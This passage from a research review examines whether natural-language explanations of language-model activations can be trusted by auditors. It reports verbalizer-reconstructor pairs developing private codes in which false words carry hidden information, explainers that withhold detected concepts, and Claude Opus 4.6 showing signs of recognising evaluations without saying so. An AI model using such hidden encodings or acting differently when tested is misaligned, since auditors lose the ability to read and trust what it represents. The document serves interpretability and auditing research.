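Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims on all three models and kept most of the useful information, but at least 60% of their checkable claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't compare claims with the source text either, so the reason for the improvement isn't clear. Lek and colleagues add that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

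### Editing claims and replacing the reconstructor

If the reconstruction depends on a claim in the explanation, changing that claim should make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto tested this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where a mismatched activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1, the original explanations scored 0.84. When a language model replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, only 2.1 per cent of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05.

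The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar method recovered that topic only 28 per cent of the time. The edits also need checking, because one language model often rewrote the text around the claim as well, which inflated the apparent share about sevenfold.

When Dingeto paraphrased the whole explanation, the score fell only to 0.75, but masking the content words reduced it to 0.04. The score therefore depends much more on the general meaning than on individual facts. Many activations may not contain these facts at all, since linear probes recovered specific details only about a third as well as the general topic.

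Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on synthetic stories, where the true content was known exactly. One story featured Mia, a forest and a compass. The explanation placed Mia at a market with a mirror, yet changing "mirror" to another object made the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer and reconstructor had learned a private code in which false words carried useful information. This happened in all five ordinary training runs.

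Testing with a reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's descriptions revealed these codes. The original reconstructor's output depended on the coded words in 53 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 8 to 23 per cent for the independent one, while true claims kept their effect. Paraphrasing wouldn't necessarily reveal such a code, because a paraphrase would still mention a mirror. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against codes based on exact wording or word order, but weaker evidence against codes based on false content.

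Dingeto's remedy trains the target model itself, adding linear classifiers that keep chosen facts readable in its activations. This removed the codes in the synthetic models. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44 per cent of the context words that the verbalizer named were correct with the remedy, compared with 6 per cent without it. But the remedy covers only facts chosen in advance, and much of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.

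### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a claim that affects the reconstruction may describe the activation's role wrongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) gives the example of an explanation with two parts: the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good without the statement about softening bad news, or with a false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

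This argument is about what the reconstruction score can establish, and doesn't show that the explanations are usually wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose a check based on one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments. A researcher edits a statement in an explanation, reconstructs an activation from both versions, and adds the difference to the target model's activation. If the target's behaviour changes as one would expect if the statement were true, that supports the statement. In the original experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation made Claude Opus 4.6 change the end of its rhyme to match about half the time.

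The check is harder to apply to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of it in the explanations of more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards awareness, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. The experiments show that the explanations track something relevant to testing, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

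### When the question supplies the answer

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers to answer questions about activations. Each prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, where the method inserts the activations. Anthropic's online account of the work, also titled *Activation Oracles*, describes one training task as predicting the text just before or after the token that an activation came from.

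Explainers that answer questions about an activation come closest to the strong-decoder problem. The activation takes the place of the VAE's code, and the question takes the place of the previous words. If the explainer can answer from the question and its general knowledge, using the activation can't improve the answer. The loss then doesn't reward using the activation, though it also has no equivalent of the VAE's KL term, which penalises using the code.

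Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that common tests can't detect this problem. In these tests, an explainer reads activations from a prompt and answers a question about its subject, for example naming a country's currency. A trained explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 per cent over six such tasks. The same language model also got 64 per cent when it was given the prompt instead of the activations.

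They then trained target models on invented people with invented attributes. The explainers had not been trained on these facts and got none right, even though the targets had learned them. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the explainer on the facts. It averaged 27 per cent accuracy with a target that had not learned them, compared with 24 per cent in a similar test with a target that had learned such facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for part of both figures. Still, an explainer that reported only what the target had learned should have failed when the target had learned none of the facts.

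*When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026) describes explainers that received information but didn't report it. After fine-tuning on a particular concept, they failed to name that concept in other activations and were usually confident in their wrong answers. The researchers' online summary reports that a linear classifier could still detect the concept inside the explainer, and that disabling some of the explainer's later layers restored the correct answer.

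### The text-inversion objection

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) raises another concern, which it calls text inversion. An explainer trained to recover nearby text can answer many questions by reconstructing the target model's recent input, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. Its answers then depend on the activation but give an auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript.

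*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests that controlled for this. In one, the target model worked on puzzles with or without a necessary piece of information. The researchers used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either case. When the explainer received activations from the same phrase in both cases, it gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified what was missing. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12 regardless of the problem. These failures don't prove that the explainer overlooked a signal, because the researchers didn't establish that those activations contained the answers.

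They also ran the explainer without activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more than it did with activations, so its answers were poor evidence of what the target was hiding. But the explainer detected weak steering towards a pirate persona before the target's text had visibly changed. Karvonen and colleagues likewise report recovering facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model and that didn't appear in the input. Their explainers had more varied training than the ones Li and colleagues tested, which may explain the better result.

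### Models with a hidden word

The best evidence against the objection comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of four open models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three versions of a model the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and explained their activations with the NLA verbalizer trained on the original model. At prompt positions, the explanations included the version's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 per cent. The text and the verbalizer were the same in each comparison, so the difference must have come from the activations.

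In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues extended this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the altered models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message.

They also added and subtracted activations to form analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, the explanations named the expected fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. No single text produced the combined vector, so the verbalizer couldn't simply have recovered a source text. It may still have completed some analogies from its own knowledge.

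These results show that NLA explanations can reveal information beyond the visible text. They don't show that the question-answering explainers in Jakkli and colleagues' experiments can do the same. Also, a word reinforced by fine-tuning is probably easier to detect than a passing intention.

### Which checks show that a text depends on the activation

The most convincing checks change the activation and keep the prompt, question and explainer the same. The other checks in the table test individual claims.

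| Check | What a positive result shows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Run the explainer without activations, and give an ordinary model the transcript | The answer needs more than the question, general knowledge and visible text | The ordinary model may just be worse at the task |
| Swap in the activation from a similar input with a different answer | The text carries information specific to the input | Text inversion |
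| Use the same text with different internal states, as in the hidden-word models | The text reveals something about the model beyond what it read | Wrong details elsewhere in the explanation |
| Edit one claim and reconstruct again | The reconstruction depends on that claim | The claim is false but points in a useful direction |
| Replace the reconstructor with an independent one | The words carry information outside the original pair | The claim is still false |
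| Steer the target with an edited claim | The activation affects behaviour as the claim predicts | Another description predicts the same effect |

None of these checks can show that an explanation is complete. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations of activations right next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model lacks a safety-relevant belief just because an explanation doesn't mention it.
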